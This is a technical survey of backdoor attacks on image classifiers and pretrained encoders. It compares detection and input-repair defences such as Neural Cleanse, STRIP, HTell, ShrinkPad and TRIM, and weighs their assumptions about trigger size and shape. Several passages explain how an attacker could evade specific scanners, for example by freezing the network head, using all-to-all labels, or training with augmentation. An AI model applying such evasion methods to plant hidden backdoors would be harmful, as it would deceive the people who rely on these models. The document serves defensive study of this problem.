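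The two older methods did much worse in the same tests. With a silhouette threshold of 0.10, activation clustering detected every traffic-sign class with a BadNets patch but also flagged 59.5% of the clean classes. At 0.15, it detected only 3.3% of the patched classes. These figures are for the silhouette score alone, not exclusionary reclassification, which Chen and colleagues had found more reliable.

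Spectral signatures removed at most 174 of the 400 poisoned images in ten tests on ImageNet, and none in one test. The poisoned class had 800 genuine images and 400 poisoned ones, and Wang and colleagues removed the top-ranked 15%. If that means 15% of the class, they removed 180 images, so even a perfect ranking would have left 220 poisoned images behind. In the best case, nearly all the removed images were poisoned, and the main error was assuming too low a limit on the poisoned share. The ranking itself failed in the test that removed no poisoned images.

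### Quiet neurons and powerful neurons

A defender who has only the finished model can still examine its neurons. In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, two of whom also co-wrote *BadNets*, proposed fine-pruning. The method assumes that the neurons that detect the trigger are inactive on clean images, which don't contain it. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the defender removes neurons that are inactive on clean images until accuracy on a trusted test set has fallen by a chosen amount, then retrains the network.

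The traffic-sign network in *BadNets* fits this assumption because it has three groups of neurons that fire only on the trigger. If the assumption holds, the method works for a patch of any size or shape. But a trigger made of ordinary features could violate it. In a face recogniser, for example, a sunglasses trigger might excite neurons that already respond to glasses in clean photographs, and pruning would then spare them. An attacker who controls training could also make the trigger use the same neurons as ordinary images. Chen and colleagues also object that the method lowers accuracy and needs trusted images, which may be expensive to collect.

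ABS searches for neurons that strongly affect the output, rather than neurons that stay quiet. It assumes that a single neuron, or a small group that acts like one, can carry the backdoor. Using clean images, it raises the activation of one neuron at a time and measures how the output changes. If one label's score rises sharply regardless of what the images show, ABS treats that neuron as suspect. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, note that this requires a lot of computation in networks with many layers.

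The first step needs no assumption about the trigger's appearance, but ABS then uses trigger inversion to check whether some change to the image can excite the suspect neuron. For a patch, this again means searching for a mask and a pattern. The assumption about neurons can also fail. If many neurons each contribute a little to the backdoor, raising the activation of any one of them may have no visible effect. In an all-to-all attack, the neuron that detects the trigger should push different images towards different labels, so no single label would stand out.

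### STRIP and the all-to-all attack

STRIP checks incoming images while the model is in use. It mixes each image with many randomly chosen clean images and measures how much the model's predictions vary. When a clean picture of a ship is mixed with a cat, a horse or a truck, the prediction should change with the mixture. If the ship carries an all-to-one trigger, STRIP assumes that the model will keep returning the target label whatever the image is mixed with.

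To measure this, the program makes N mixtures and records pₙᵢ, the probability of class i for mixture n. It then computes the average entropy

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

Entropy is low when the model is confident and high when it spreads probability over several classes. Suppose the model gives a triggered mixture a probability of 0.97 for the target label and divides the rest equally among nine other classes. The entropy is then about 0.29 bits. A clean mixture with probability 0.5 each for "ship" and "cat" has an entropy of 1 bit. The defender measures H for clean images, sets a threshold that only a small share of them fall below, and rejects any incoming image with a lower value.

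The formula contains no patch size, position or outline, but the trigger must still work after the images are mixed. When another picture shows through a patch, the patch's colours change, and a network that responds only to the exact original texture might no longer recognise it.

An all-to-all attack defeats STRIP even if the trigger survives perfectly, because the label depends on the object as well as the patch. Suppose the attacker trains the model to label each triggered CIFAR-10 image as the next class, so that ships are labeled as trucks and cats as deer. Without the trigger, an ideally backdoored model gives a mixture of ship and cat a probability of 0.5 for each of those classes. With the trigger, it gives 0.5 to "truck" and 0.5 to "deer". The entropy is 1 bit in both cases, whether the patch is 3×3 or 20×20, because entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on which classes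 they belong to.

A real network's probabilities will not shift this neatly, so the entropies may differ somewhat, but the defender has no reason to expect lower entropies for triggered images. TaCT weakens the same assumption less, by making the trigger work only on images from certain classes. Wang and colleagues, who developed PiDAn, consider this dependence on a dominant trigger a limitation of both STRIP and ABS.

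### Scanning the weights

Some scanners need neither images nor a reconstructed trigger. Hossain and Oates compress the weights of each layer to a common size, extract a few statistical features from them and train a classifier to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. They present the method's lack of assumptions about the trigger as an advantage. But their tests on image classifiers used only networks that read handwritten digits, and every backdoored network had the same trigger, a white 4×4 patch in the lower right corner that made it classify a 0 as a 9. They trained on 400 networks and tested on 50, with an AUC of 0.91. The method may have learned to detect only the effects of this one patch, so these results don't show that it works for other triggers.

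In 2026, Yu and colleagues published DFBScanner, which uses a much broader test. It examines only the weights and biases of the final layer, where training on stamped images tends to make the target class look unusual. In some networks the target's average weight was larger, and in others its bias was larger or its weights were spread differently. Because the signs vary, the program can calculate up to 62 indicators for each class, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector and how far each of these lies from the other classes' values. It averages a selection of them into one score per class and compares the list of scores with the average list from clean models. If the two lists differ too much, it classifies the model as backdoored and the class with the highest score as the suspected target.

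DFBScanner detected 97.22% of 4,320 all-to-one backdoored models and flagged 4.19% of 382 clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. The lower false-positive rate in the paper's abstract, 0.95%, comes from a smaller subset. On networks backdoored with eight other patches, which differed in size, position and colour, it detected at least 31 of 32 models for four of the five architectures trained on CIFAR-10. For the fifth, a small network called CNN6, it detected only 8 of 32. The new patches are probably not the main cause of this low rate, because CNN6 also had the lowest detection rate in the main test on CIFAR-10, at 66%. Yu and colleagues think the anomaly that DFBScanner looks for is diluted in CNN6 because the network ends in several fully connected layers.

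HTell is a second scanner from the same group. It tests the model's head, the last part of the network, which turns features into a label. Yu and colleagues feed the head random numbers in place of a real image's features. They assume that a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that belongs to the target label, so random points should land there unusually often. HTell usually averages the probability of each class over the random inputs and flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold. In tests on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, it detected 99.03% of the backdoors, with a false-positive rate of 2.11%.

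HTell also detected 354 of the 360 models with the eight varied patches. Each patch appeared in 45 models, so even if all six misses involved the same patch, HTell would still have detected 39 of its 45 models. The main test also included blended images and warps. The experiments therefore support the claim that HTell works without assumptions about the patch's appearance, at least for the kinds of trigger in the collection.

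The defender still has to calibrate the scanner. HTell's settings came from 85 clean models and 485 models with known backdoors, which resembles the second position's use of home-made backdoors. An experiment with DFBScanner suggests that calibration does not depend closely on which attacks are included. When Yu and colleagues calibrated it with a random half of the attacks, detection fell by at most 3 percentage points.

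The architecture mattered more, because the best distribution for the random numbers depended on it. In one type of network, HTell detected 98.1% of the backdoors when the numbers followed a normal distribution, but 57.1% when they were uniform between 0 and 1. In another type, it detected 81.3% with the normal distribution and 99.1% with the uniform one. A defender with an unfamiliar architecture would need to train new models to find the right distribution. Detection was also somewhat harder at low poisoning rates, with HTell detecting 43 of 48 models when 1% of the images were poisoned and all 48 when 10% were.

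An all-to-all attack has no single target label whose region should grow, so HTell's usual rule does not apply. Yu and colleagues instead compared the model's whole list of class responses with that of clean models, and this variant detected 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors. DFBScanner already makes such a comparison and detected all 120 all-to-all backdoors in its own test. Either comparison can reveal a backdoor, but not which labels it affects.

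An attacker who knows about these scanners can evade them without changing the trigger. The attacker first trains a clean model, then freezes its head and trains the backdoor into the earlier layers, so the head keeps its clean weights. HTell detected only 10.7% of such models on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs, while their clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. When Yu and colleagues moved the random inputs back to the last block of the feature extractor, detection rose to 92.1% and 89.3%. But an attacker who expected this could try freezing that block too.

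## Fourth position: cover or repaint parts of each input image

A backdoor has no effect unless the input image contains the trigger, so a defender can leave the model unchanged and alter the incoming images instead. If a program covers, moves or repaints the part of an image that contains the trigger, the model should return the true label. Any trigger that matters is already in the image, so the defender can skip the search for a trigger pattern that Neural Cleanse runs on the model.

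Many of these defences need only the model's predictions, so a customer of an online service could use them. They can also work against all-to-all attacks, which defeat STRIP, because removing the patch restores the true label no matter which wrong label the attacker chose. But the defence has to process every image, most of which have no trigger, and any damage to those images lowers clean accuracy.

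### Moving the patch

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li and colleagues measured how closely the patch at test time has to match the one from training. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 black and grey square in the bottom-right corner. The ASR was 100% with the square in its original place and below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels. They also changed the grey pixels from their original value of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Darkening them made the ASR fall steeply, while lightening them had no effect. The backdoor apparently needed enough contrast in that spot rather than an exact shade.

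The defence, ShrinkPad, follows from the result on position. It shrinks the image by a few pixels, then adds a black border of random width on each side to restore the original size, which makes the patch smaller and moves it. Shrinking by four pixels reduced the ASR of a black and white square from 100% to 1.6% on one network and 1.5% on the other. Clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 87.6% on the first network and from 94.1% to 91.4% on the second. Shrinking by only two pixels left ASRs of 22.7% and 14.9%.

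A left-right flip worked as well against this square and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But it failed against the label-consistent attack, which poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so their labels look correct. That attack's trigger is symmetrical, so a flip leaves it in place, and the ASR stayed above 95%. Changing the appearance of the whole image did not help. Random noise strong enough to cut clean accuracy to 36.4% left the square's ASR at 100%.

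ShrinkPad thus relies on the backdoor working only in one place and at one size. An attacker can avoid this limitation by randomly flipping, shrinking and padding the stamped images during training. When Li and colleagues did this, the ASR of the square stayed at 100% after both defences. It dropped sharply again if the defender shrank the images by more than the attacker had allowed for, but the defender does not know that amount. The stronger attack also worked on a few printed and photographed pictures, where the ordinary attack failed. An attacker who plans to put a sticker in front of a camera has to train for such variation anyway, so ShrinkPad is likely to be weakest against physical triggers.

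The patch's texture also matters. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compared several defences that treat the input image. On CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad with four pixels of padding reduced the ASR of a white 3×3 patch from 99.5% to 3.1%, but the ASR of a coloured patch of the same size was still 70.1%, and it rose to 88.3% with eight pixels of padding. The network apparently still recognised the coloured patch after it had shrunk and moved, so a good result on the white patch does not carry over to every other 3×3 patch.

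### Removing the region that decides the label

Other defences try to find the trigger and cover or repaint only that part of the image. They often start from a saliency map, which scores each part of the image by how much it contributed to the predicted label. The usual method, GradCAM, computes the map from the network's internal activations and gradients, so the defender needs access to the weights.

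SentiNet, a defence from 2018, cuts out the most salient region of the input image and pastes it onto clean images of other things. If most of those images then receive the same label as the original, the region probably contains a trigger, because a piece of an ordinary object should not have this effect so often. SentiNet also pastes in a meaningless pattern of the same shape, which helps to show whether the labels change because of what the region contains or only because it hides the objects underneath.

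Februus, from 2020, removes the salient region and fills the gap with a plausible replacement from a generative network, and the model then classifies the repaired image. The defender has to choose how salient a region must be before Februus removes it. Sun and colleagues tried three thresholds, using a newer version of GradCAM, on a CIFAR-10 model with a single coloured pixel as the trigger. Clean accuracy was 93.7% without the defence. At the lowest threshold, which removes the most, the ASR was 0.9% and clean accuracy was 74.7%. The figures were 2.4% and 85.1% at the middle threshold, and 29.5% and 90.8% at the highest.

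The best threshold also differed between attacks. In their main comparison, Sun and colleagues used the best one for each attack. This favours Februus, because a defender who does not know the trigger could not make that choice.

### How large does a cover have to be?

Suppose a defender without a saliency map slides an opaque 8×8 square over a 32×32 image. The cover fits in 25² = 625 places. If a 3×3 patch is near the middle of the image, the cover hides it completely in

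(8 − 3 + 1)² = 36

of those places. If the patch is right in the corner, like the standard BadNets square, only one place works, because the cover cannot extend past the edge of the image.

The defender needs to try only 25 of the 625 places. If the covers are placed every six pixels, five across and five down, any 3×3 patch lies completely under at least one of them. Some masking defences use this kind of argument to prove that at least one cover will hide any patch up to an assumed size.

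An 8×8 cover hides at most 64 of the 144 pixels in a 12×12 patch, leaving at least 80 (56%) visible. The trigger may or may not still work, since the cropped triggers that Xiang and colleagues tested varied widely in ASR.

To hide the whole patch, the defender needs a cover of at least 12×12 pixels, which is 14% of the image. A 20×20 trigger needs a cover over 39% of the image, which may also hide the bird or ship that the model is supposed to recognise. The cover has to be at least as large as the trigger but small enough to leave the object visible, so this defence still assumes a small trigger, even though the defender never searches for one. The size limit depends on how much of the image can be covered before the classifier stops recognising the object, whereas in Neural Cleanse it depends on how many pixels must change to make the model predict the other labels.

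### Repainting with a masked autoencoder

Sun and colleagues used a program to choose which parts to cover. It relies on a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images with most of their pieces missing. The autoencoder divides an image into 14×14 squares and can often restore the content when three quarters of them are hidden. It is unlikely to restore a hidden trigger, because the trigger is unrelated to the rest of the image.

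The program hides a random three quarters of the squares, has the autoencoder fill them in, and does this with 25 different masks. It then gives every square two scores:

- The image-similarity score is high if the repainted square looks very different from the original.
- The label-consistency score is high if the model's label often changes when that square is hidden.

Both scores are noisy at first. In ten more rounds, the program hides groups of high-scoring squares, favouring adjacent ones. It raises the scores of the hidden squares if the label changes and lowers them if it does not. Finally, it repaints the squares with the highest scores and runs the model on the result to get a label.

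The two scores are weaker on different trigger sizes. For a single coloured pixel on CIFAR-10, the image-similarity score alone left an ASR of 20.0%, while the label-consistency score alone left 0.5%. One pixel hardly changes how similar two images look, but it can change the label. For a coloured 3×3 patch, the scores left ASRs of 2.9% and 1.7% respectively. With both scores, the ASR was 0.6% for the pixel and 0.5% for the patch.

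In tests with checkerboards of different sizes, the label-consistency version got worse as the trigger grew, because random masks no longer removed all of it. By a rough calculation, a mask that hides 147 of the 196 squares covers the whole trigger 75% of the time if the trigger touches one square, 31% if it touches four, 7% if it touches nine and less than 1% if it touches sixteen. With sixteen squares, 25 random masks would probably all leave part of the trigger visible. Hiding only part of it may be enough to change the label, but the defender cannot count on that.

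The size of the trigger relative to the squares matters. On photographs of 224×224 pixels, each square is 16×16 pixels, so a 15×15 icon is a small trigger. On ten ImageNet classes, a larger version of the autoencoder using image similarity alone left ASRs of 20.5% and 31.0% for two such icons. With label consistency alone, the ASRs were 1.6% and 0.7%.

The complete method still selects at most a quarter of the squares, raising its score threshold if necessary, on the grounds that a trigger should not dominate the image. On a 32×32 image, that is the area of a 16×16 patch. The preference for neighbouring squares also favours connected triggers, though the method coped well with checkerboards in all four corners. It was less effective against triggers that differed from image to image, with an ASR after the defence of 10.5% for irregular curves on CIFAR-10 and 21.4% for colour patches on traffic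 signs. Sun and colleagues leave triggers that cover the whole image to future work.

Repainting lowered clean accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, from 93.3% to 92.5%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 59.0%, or to 69.5% with the larger autoencoder. Accuracy on triggered images was higher, at 67.9% and 73.9% respectively. This is probably because the program repaints the trigger when there is one, and otherwise repaints parts of the object that the classifier needs.

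### Vision transformers and pretrained encoders

A vision transformer is a network that cuts each image into square pieces before processing it, so the pieces are easy to remove or rearrange. Patch processing, a defence from 2023, drops or shuffles these pieces and records whether the predicted label changes.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, tested this method on pretrained encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs use to classify or describe the image. When the encoder was a transformer, patch processing detected 82.97% of the triggered images but also flagged 26.78% of the clean ones. When it was a convolutional network under the same attack, patch processing detected 63.11% of the triggered images and flagged 31.84% of the clean ones. Huang and colleagues think rearranging pieces has less effect on a convolutional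 network.

Their own method, BackdoorIDS, published in March 2026, works with both types of encoder. It divides the image into 16×16 tiles and blacks them out one by one in random order, recording the embedding each time. The embedding of a clean image should change gradually, while that of a triggered image should stay almost the same until the trigger fails, then jump. The program stops when three quarters of the tiles are black, because by then the embeddings of clean images also change a lot.

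To find the jump, the program measures the average distance between the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a factor s. It then groups the embeddings, using this value as the largest gap allowed between neighbours in a group. If there is more than one group, it flags the image. Huang and colleagues tested the method on four attacks, one of them on two types of encoder:

| Attack | Trigger | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
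|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | White 10×10 square on 32×32 | 95.78% | 17.38% |
| Drupe | White 10×10 square on 32×32 | 82.75% | 19.18% |
| BadCLIP, convolutional | 32×32 patch on 224×224 | 93.08% | 28.38% |
| BadCLIP, transformer | 32×32 patch on 224×224 | 95.84% | 25.76% |
| BadVision | Faint pattern over the whole image | 97.00% | 23.78% |

The last row is good evidence that the method does not need a patch, but the false alarms are a serious drawback. Only 5% of the test images carried a trigger, so more than three quarters of the images flagged in the BadEncoder test were clean. On the BadCLIP transformer, a grid of 8×8 tiles reduced the false alarm rate to 6.67% but also lowered the detection rate to 86.4%. The factor s involves the same trade-off, and Huang and colleagues set it to 5 for small networks and 50 for large pretrained ones.

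None of these patches was as small as the standard BadNets square. The 10×10 square covers almost 10% of the image, and the BadCLIP patch about 2%. The method has no upper limit on trigger size, but it could miss a tiny trigger because the program never blacks out the last quarter of the tiles. If the whole trigger fits in one tile, there is a 25% chance that the tile stays visible. The trigger would then keep working, the embedding would not jump, and the program would probably pass the image as clean.

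### TRIM

TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy presented in September 2026, replaces the fixed grid with the outlines of objects in the image. They claim it needs no assumptions about the trigger's type, shape or location. The defender needs no clean images and no access to the model beyond its predictions.

The program uses the Segment Anything Model, a general tool for finding objects and regions, to divide the image into parts. It discards very small parts and any part larger than 25% of the image, which is more likely to be the main object or the background. It repaints each remaining part in turn and runs the classifier on the result. If the label changes, the program marks that part as suspicious. It then repaints all the suspicious parts of the original image together and returns the new label. It also stores a description of every part it has examined, so that it can recognise a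 trigger that appears again.

The lowest ASR in the paper's abstract, 1.16%, comes from the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 trigger. TRIM reduced the ASR for that attack from 99.01%, but clean accuracy also fell from 92.03% to 82.53%. The clean accuracy of 87.87% in the abstract comes from a different attack, for which the ASR after the defence was 6.13%. On the ordinary BadNets patch, TRIM reduced the ASR from 97.17% to 3.30%, with a clean accuracy of 87.22%. The ASR on the all-to-all version of BadNets was similar, at 3.41%. The average ASR over five attacks was 3.77%.

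Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested three patch sizes, but most of their results are for 3×3 patches. With 7×7 patches on CIFAR-10, the average ASR over three attacks was 1.07%, so the larger patch was no harder to remove. Their 24×24 patch, used on 256×256 photographs, covers 0.88% of the image, the same share as a 3×3 patch on a 32×32 image. The 7×7 patch covers the largest share, but this is still less than 5%, far below the 25% limit. A trigger above that limit, such as Koffas's 17×17 patches, would escape examination if the segmentation tool outlined it as one part. In one set of tests, the program also discarded parts smaller than 32 pixels, so it could miss a trigger of a few pixels on a large photograph.

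The 25% limit came from tests with known triggers. On CIFAR-10, the ASR after the defence was 7.5% with a limit of 10%, about 2% with a limit of 20% or 30%, and 8.5% with no limit. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy then used 25% in all their other experiments, whatever the attack. This is fair to the competing defences, but it does not show that 25% would suit much larger triggers.

TRIM also assumes that the segmentation tool can separate the trigger from its surroundings. It worked well against triggers that look like real objects, reducing the ASR from 91.61% to 5.13%. It worked less well against triggers that varied from image to image, where the ASR after the defence was 16.34%. The tests do not fully support the claim about trigger type. They included a blended attack, but the main comparison used 3×3 triggers, so this was presumably a faint patch and not a picture mixed into the whole image.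 They did not include warps, which have no region to cut out.

Another assumption is that repainting a single part is enough to change the label. If an image contains two triggers and either can set off the backdoor alone, removing one doesn't change the label, so the program may flag neither. In a test with two separate triggers, the ASR after the defence was only 3.45%, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that TRIM can miss triggers when removing them one at a time doesn't change the label. An attacker might exploit this by stamping the same patch in two places, if the backdoor responds to both.

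The results with the 24×24 patch also depended heavily on how much the program repainted. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 79.11% and the ASR was 90.7%. When TRIM repainted only the most suspicious parts, the figures were 78.5% and 3.6%. A setting that repainted more reduced clean accuracy to 38.2% and left a higher ASR of 12.1%. A defender without clean images or known triggers would have no direct way to tell which setting worked better.

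## Does a scan of the model survive a trigger of the wrong size or shape?

When the attacker's patch does not fit a scanner's assumptions, the scanner may recover a pattern that looks little like the patch but still flag the model, because one label remains unusually easy to reach. The poor match is a problem if the defender wants to use the pattern to repair the model. That label may also no longer stand out, in which case the scanner reports the backdoored model as clean. This is worse because the defender then sees no reason to repair it.

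The first disagreement among the four positions is about which of these errors to expect. Defenders who search for small triggers expect a large or oddly shaped patch to blur the recovered pattern at worst. Supporters of the other positions argue, in part, that such a patch also hides the backdoor.

Neural Cleanse can reconstruct the trigger badly yet flag the target label, or reconstruct it well yet miss the label, because it compares the masks for different labels with each other, not with the planted patch. A mask that covers only a small part of the patch reproduces the trigger poorly, but its small size makes the target label easier to flag.

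### Poor likenesses in models that the scan flagged

The clearest examples of a mismatch that did not prevent detection are the two Trojan face models, where the recovered masks were several times smaller than the planted triggers and in different places. Wang and colleagues also measured the difference inside the networks by averaging, over 1,000 images, the activations of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the backdoor. In the traffic-sign model, the average was 42.86 on clean images, 304.05 with the planted square and 270.11 with the recovered pattern, so the recovered pattern produced 87% of the planted trigger's increase over clean images. In the Trojan model with a square trigger, the averages were 2.14, 17.11 and 8.10, so the recovered pattern produced only 40% of the increase, but the scan flagged this model as well as the traffic-sign model.

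The random colours, triangles and checkerboards in the same study did not hide the backdoor either, but all of those patches were small.

A recovered pattern can also be accurate but incomplete. Wang and colleagues backdoored one traffic-sign model with nine triggers, all with the same target label. Each was a white 4×4 square in a different position, in the corners, along the edges or in the centre of the image, and each had an ASR above 90%. One run of the scan identified the target label but recovered only one of the nine triggers. That is enough for a defender to reject the model, but it doesn't show most of what the attacker can do.

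### Larger squares on traffic signs, digits and faces

Wang and colleagues tested how trigger size affects detection by enlarging a white square on 32×32-pixel traffic-sign images from 4×4 pixels (1.6% of the image) to 16×16 (25%). The network had six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The recovered mask grew with the square, but the scan still identified the target label for squares up to 14×14 pixels (19.1% of the image). With larger squares, the target label's mask was about as large as those for ordinary labels, and the average anomaly index over ten runs fell below the threshold of 2, so the scan missed the backdoor.

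As the trigger grows, the mask found for the target label should eventually stop growing. Some ordinary change can move images to each label with no backdoor involved, and once the planted trigger is larger than that change, the search can find a smaller mask by using the change instead. A very large trigger therefore makes the target label look normal, and the pattern that the search returns may be unrelated to the attack.

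The scan detected triggers that covered up to 39% of the image on faces, but only up to 18% on digits. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels, which was 1,283 for the face model and 10 for the digit model. They argue that a model with more labels needs larger changes to send every image to an ordinary label, so a larger planted trigger can still look small by comparison. But the traffic-sign model had 43 labels and a limit only slightly higher than the digit model's, so the number of labels cannot be the whole explanation. The three sets of images also differ in many other ways.

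Yao's thesis, *Practical Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), reports the same tests with the same limits. The thesis includes the Neural Cleanse work, which Yao co-authored, so it is not independent confirmation.

### The report of a limit at 8×8 pixels

In a later test, Neural Cleanse failed at a much smaller trigger size. Rah and Cho (2025), in *Reliable backdoor attack detection for various size of backdoor triggers*, tested it on networks trained on 28×28-pixel images of digits, with a white square in the bottom-right corner as the trigger. The networks had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, like the digit network in the original study. Rah and Cho poisoned 3% of the training data so that the network would classify a 9 with the square as a 0. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in 48 of 50 tests with a single pixel, 49 of 50 with a 2×2 or 3×3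 square and 47 of 50 with a 4×4 square. It detected no backdoors with 8×8 or 16×16 squares.

In Rah and Cho's results, the scan already failed on 8×8 triggers, though they describe it as failing on triggers larger than that. They tested nothing between 4×4 and 8×8, so the limit in their experiment is between 2.0% and 8.2% of the image. That conflicts with the 18% limit Wang and colleagues found on the same kind of digits.

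The attacks and searches differed in ways that might explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data, used digits of every class, and searched for one change that works on all images. Rah and Cho measured the change needed to turn a 9 into each other digit. A few strokes can turn a 9 into a 4 or a 7, while one change that turns every digit into a 7 has to be much larger. If the ordinary labels needed only small masks in the later experiment, the mask for an 8×8 trigger would have stood out less. Neither study tested this explanation. The anomaly index is an unlikely cause, because the formula that Rah and Cho print omits the usual factor of 1.4826, which makes the index larger and detection easier.

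The result of 0 out of 50 may also be weaker evidence than it looks. The paper reports 50 tests for each size but counts detected images, so the tests may have been repeated measurements on one model rather than on 50 separately trained ones. If so, the scan consistently missed that model, but the result is little help in estimating how often it would miss another 8×8 backdoor. The average detection rate of 64.3% for Neural Cleanse is even less informative, because it depends on how many small and large squares the experimenters chose to include.

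Rah and Cho's own method detected 49 of 50 cases with 8×8 triggers and 47 of 50 with 16×16 triggers. It starts with an image that contains the trigger and, for each other label, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label. The original object is still partly visible, so restoring its true label should take an unusually small change, however large the patch is. This avoids the limit on trigger size, but it requires an image that contains the trigger, which a customer with only a new model and clean pictures doesn't have.

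### Sunglasses, tattoos and other objects

The white squares in these tests differed only in size, but real objects also differ in outline and colour. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) ran Neural Cleanse on a face recogniser backdoored with a sunglasses trigger and trained on the YouTube Face images that Wang and colleagues had also used. The recovered patterns bore little resemblance to the sunglasses in size, shape or colour.

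Neural Cleanse produced a blurred reconstruction and also failed to identify the label the attacker was targeting, so Veldanda and Garg had to supply it. Without the label, a defender would not have known which of the recovered patterns to use.

Size does not fully explain this failure. On the same set of faces, the original study detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image, and a pair of sunglasses is unlikely to cover more. The scan may have failed because of the trigger's shape, its position over the eyes, which matter for recognising a face, or the training. Veldanda and Garg found that changing settings such as the learning rate could decide whether fine-pruning worked against the sunglasses trigger, and the same may be true of a scan.

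Their other results also fit poorly with a simple rule about size. Of nine backdoored models, Neural Cleanse failed outright on the one with an all-to-all attack and had to be given the target label for six, including one whose trigger was lipstick, which is not large. It needed no help with the other two, both traffic-sign recognisers. One had a Post-it note as its trigger, the kind of small patch the method was designed for, but the other had a colour filter, which changes every pixel. The success with the filter may not be typical, since Neural Cleanse detected only 2 of the 20 filter backdoors in the *UNICORN* comparison.

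Yao tested the scan on six face recognisers whose triggers were photographed on real people: a sticker, a pattern of dots, a bandana, sunglasses, an outlined tattoo and a filled-in tattoo. Only the model with the outlined tattoo had an anomaly index above 2, so the scan missed the other five. Yao attributes the difference to size, because the outlined tattoo changed the image least. But the thesis also describes the dots and the filled-in tattoo, which the scan missed, as small triggers. The models distinguished only ten people, so the outlier test had few ordinary labels for comparison.

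Objects other than the original trigger could also set off the backdoors. In the bandana models, more than half of 26 other accessories did so in over 50% of cases, with hats and headbands among the most effective. A search only has to find one pattern that works, so a wide range of triggers should make it easier. Many of these triggers were probably large as well.

Defences with no limit on trigger size also had trouble with the six triggers. Activation clustering missed between 40.6% and 89.0% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged more than half of the clean ones. STRIP missed between 31% and 85% of the triggered images. Yao found that images with these objects activated many of the same neurons as clean images, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.74 in the last fully connected layer. So an everyday object, whatever its size, may be hard to detect because it resembles other things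 in the photographs.

### DECREE and the case for small triggers

The best evidence for the size assumption comes from a scanner for pretrained encoders. An encoder has no labels to compare, so Neural Cleanse cannot scan it directly. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECREE, which looks for the smallest mask and pattern that make the embeddings of different images nearly identical. In a backdoored encoder, the planted patch does this by moving every image's embedding towards the attacker's target.

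DECREE's search requires an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between embeddings, where 1 means they point in the same direction. DECREE then divides the norm of the mask by the largest possible norm of an input image, and classifies the encoder as backdoored if the result is below 0.1. It fixes this threshold in advance, whereas Neural Cleanse compares each label with the others.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. On 32×32-pixel images, the planted trigger was a white 10×10 square, which covers 9.8% of the image. DECREE detected all 225 backdoors in three sizes of ResNet, a common type of convolutional network. On 224×224-pixel images, the trigger was a 24×24 square, which covers 1.1% of the image, and DECREE detected 105 of 108 backdoors in ResNet50. It wrongly flagged two of the clean encoders.

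The scan also worked across a range of sizes. For white squares on 32×32 images, the averages were:

| Planted square | Score (below 0.1 means backdoored) | Norm of recovered mask, rounded | Share of image covered by the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 0.012 | 36 | 2.4% |
| 7×7 | 0.014 | 44 | 4.8% |
| 10×10 | 0.037 | 114 | 9.8% |
| 12×12 | 0.044 | 135 | 14.1% |
| 14×14 | 0.049 | 151 | 19.1% |

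All five scores are well below the threshold, but colour affected them more than size did. Replacing the white of the 10×10 square with green raised the score from 0.037 to 0.082, while random colours lowered it to 0.016. If the effects of size and colour multiplied, a green 14×14 square would score about 0.108 and escape detection. Feng and colleagues did not test that combination, so this is only a guess, but a limit measured on white squares may not hold for other textures.

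The score also differs from the share of the image that the mask covers. It is the mask's norm divided by the largest possible norm, which is 3,072 for 32×32 images with three colour values at each of their 1,024 positions. A threshold of 0.1 therefore allows a mask with a norm of 307. If the mask has one value per position, as in the paper's formula, that is equivalent to covering 30% of the image completely, which makes DECREE's idea of a small trigger quite generous.

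Feng and colleagues justify the limit by stealth, arguing that a patch covering more than 20% of the image is not a reasonable trigger. They also found that two whole-image attacks, one using a warp and the other using faint patterns that varied between images, hardly worked on encoders. The ASR was about 10%, compared with 99.73% for the patch. An attacker may therefore have less freedom with an encoder than with an ordinary classifier. But another attack, CTRL, spreads its trigger over the whole image, and this mismatch caused DECREE to miss the backdoor, with a score of about 0.23.

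### Why a limit in pixels does not carry over

An 8×8 square covers 8.2% of a 28×28 digit, 6.25% of a 32×32 traffic sign and 0.13% of a 224×224 photograph. Neural Cleanse's failure at 8×8 pixels therefore does not show that it will fail on a patch of that size in a large photograph. The 24×24 square that DECREE detected in a large photograph has nine times as many pixels as an 8×8 square, but it covers a far smaller share of the image than the 8×8 square does on a digit.

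| Scanner and test | Images | Network | Trigger | Share of image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues | Digits, 28×28 | 4 layers | Largest one detected | 18% | Detected |
| Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues | Traffic signs, 32×32 | 8 layers | 14×14 | 19.1% | Detected |
| Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues | Traffic signs, 32×32 | 8 layers | 16×16 | 25% | Missed |
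| Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues | Faces, 55×47 | 8 layers | Largest one detected | 39% | Detected |
| Neural Cleanse, Rah and Cho | Digits, 28×28 | 4 layers | 4×4 | 2.0% | Detected in 47 of 50 tests |
| Neural Cleanse, Rah and Cho | Digits, 28×28 | 4 layers | 8×8 | 8.2% | Detected in 0 of 50 tests |
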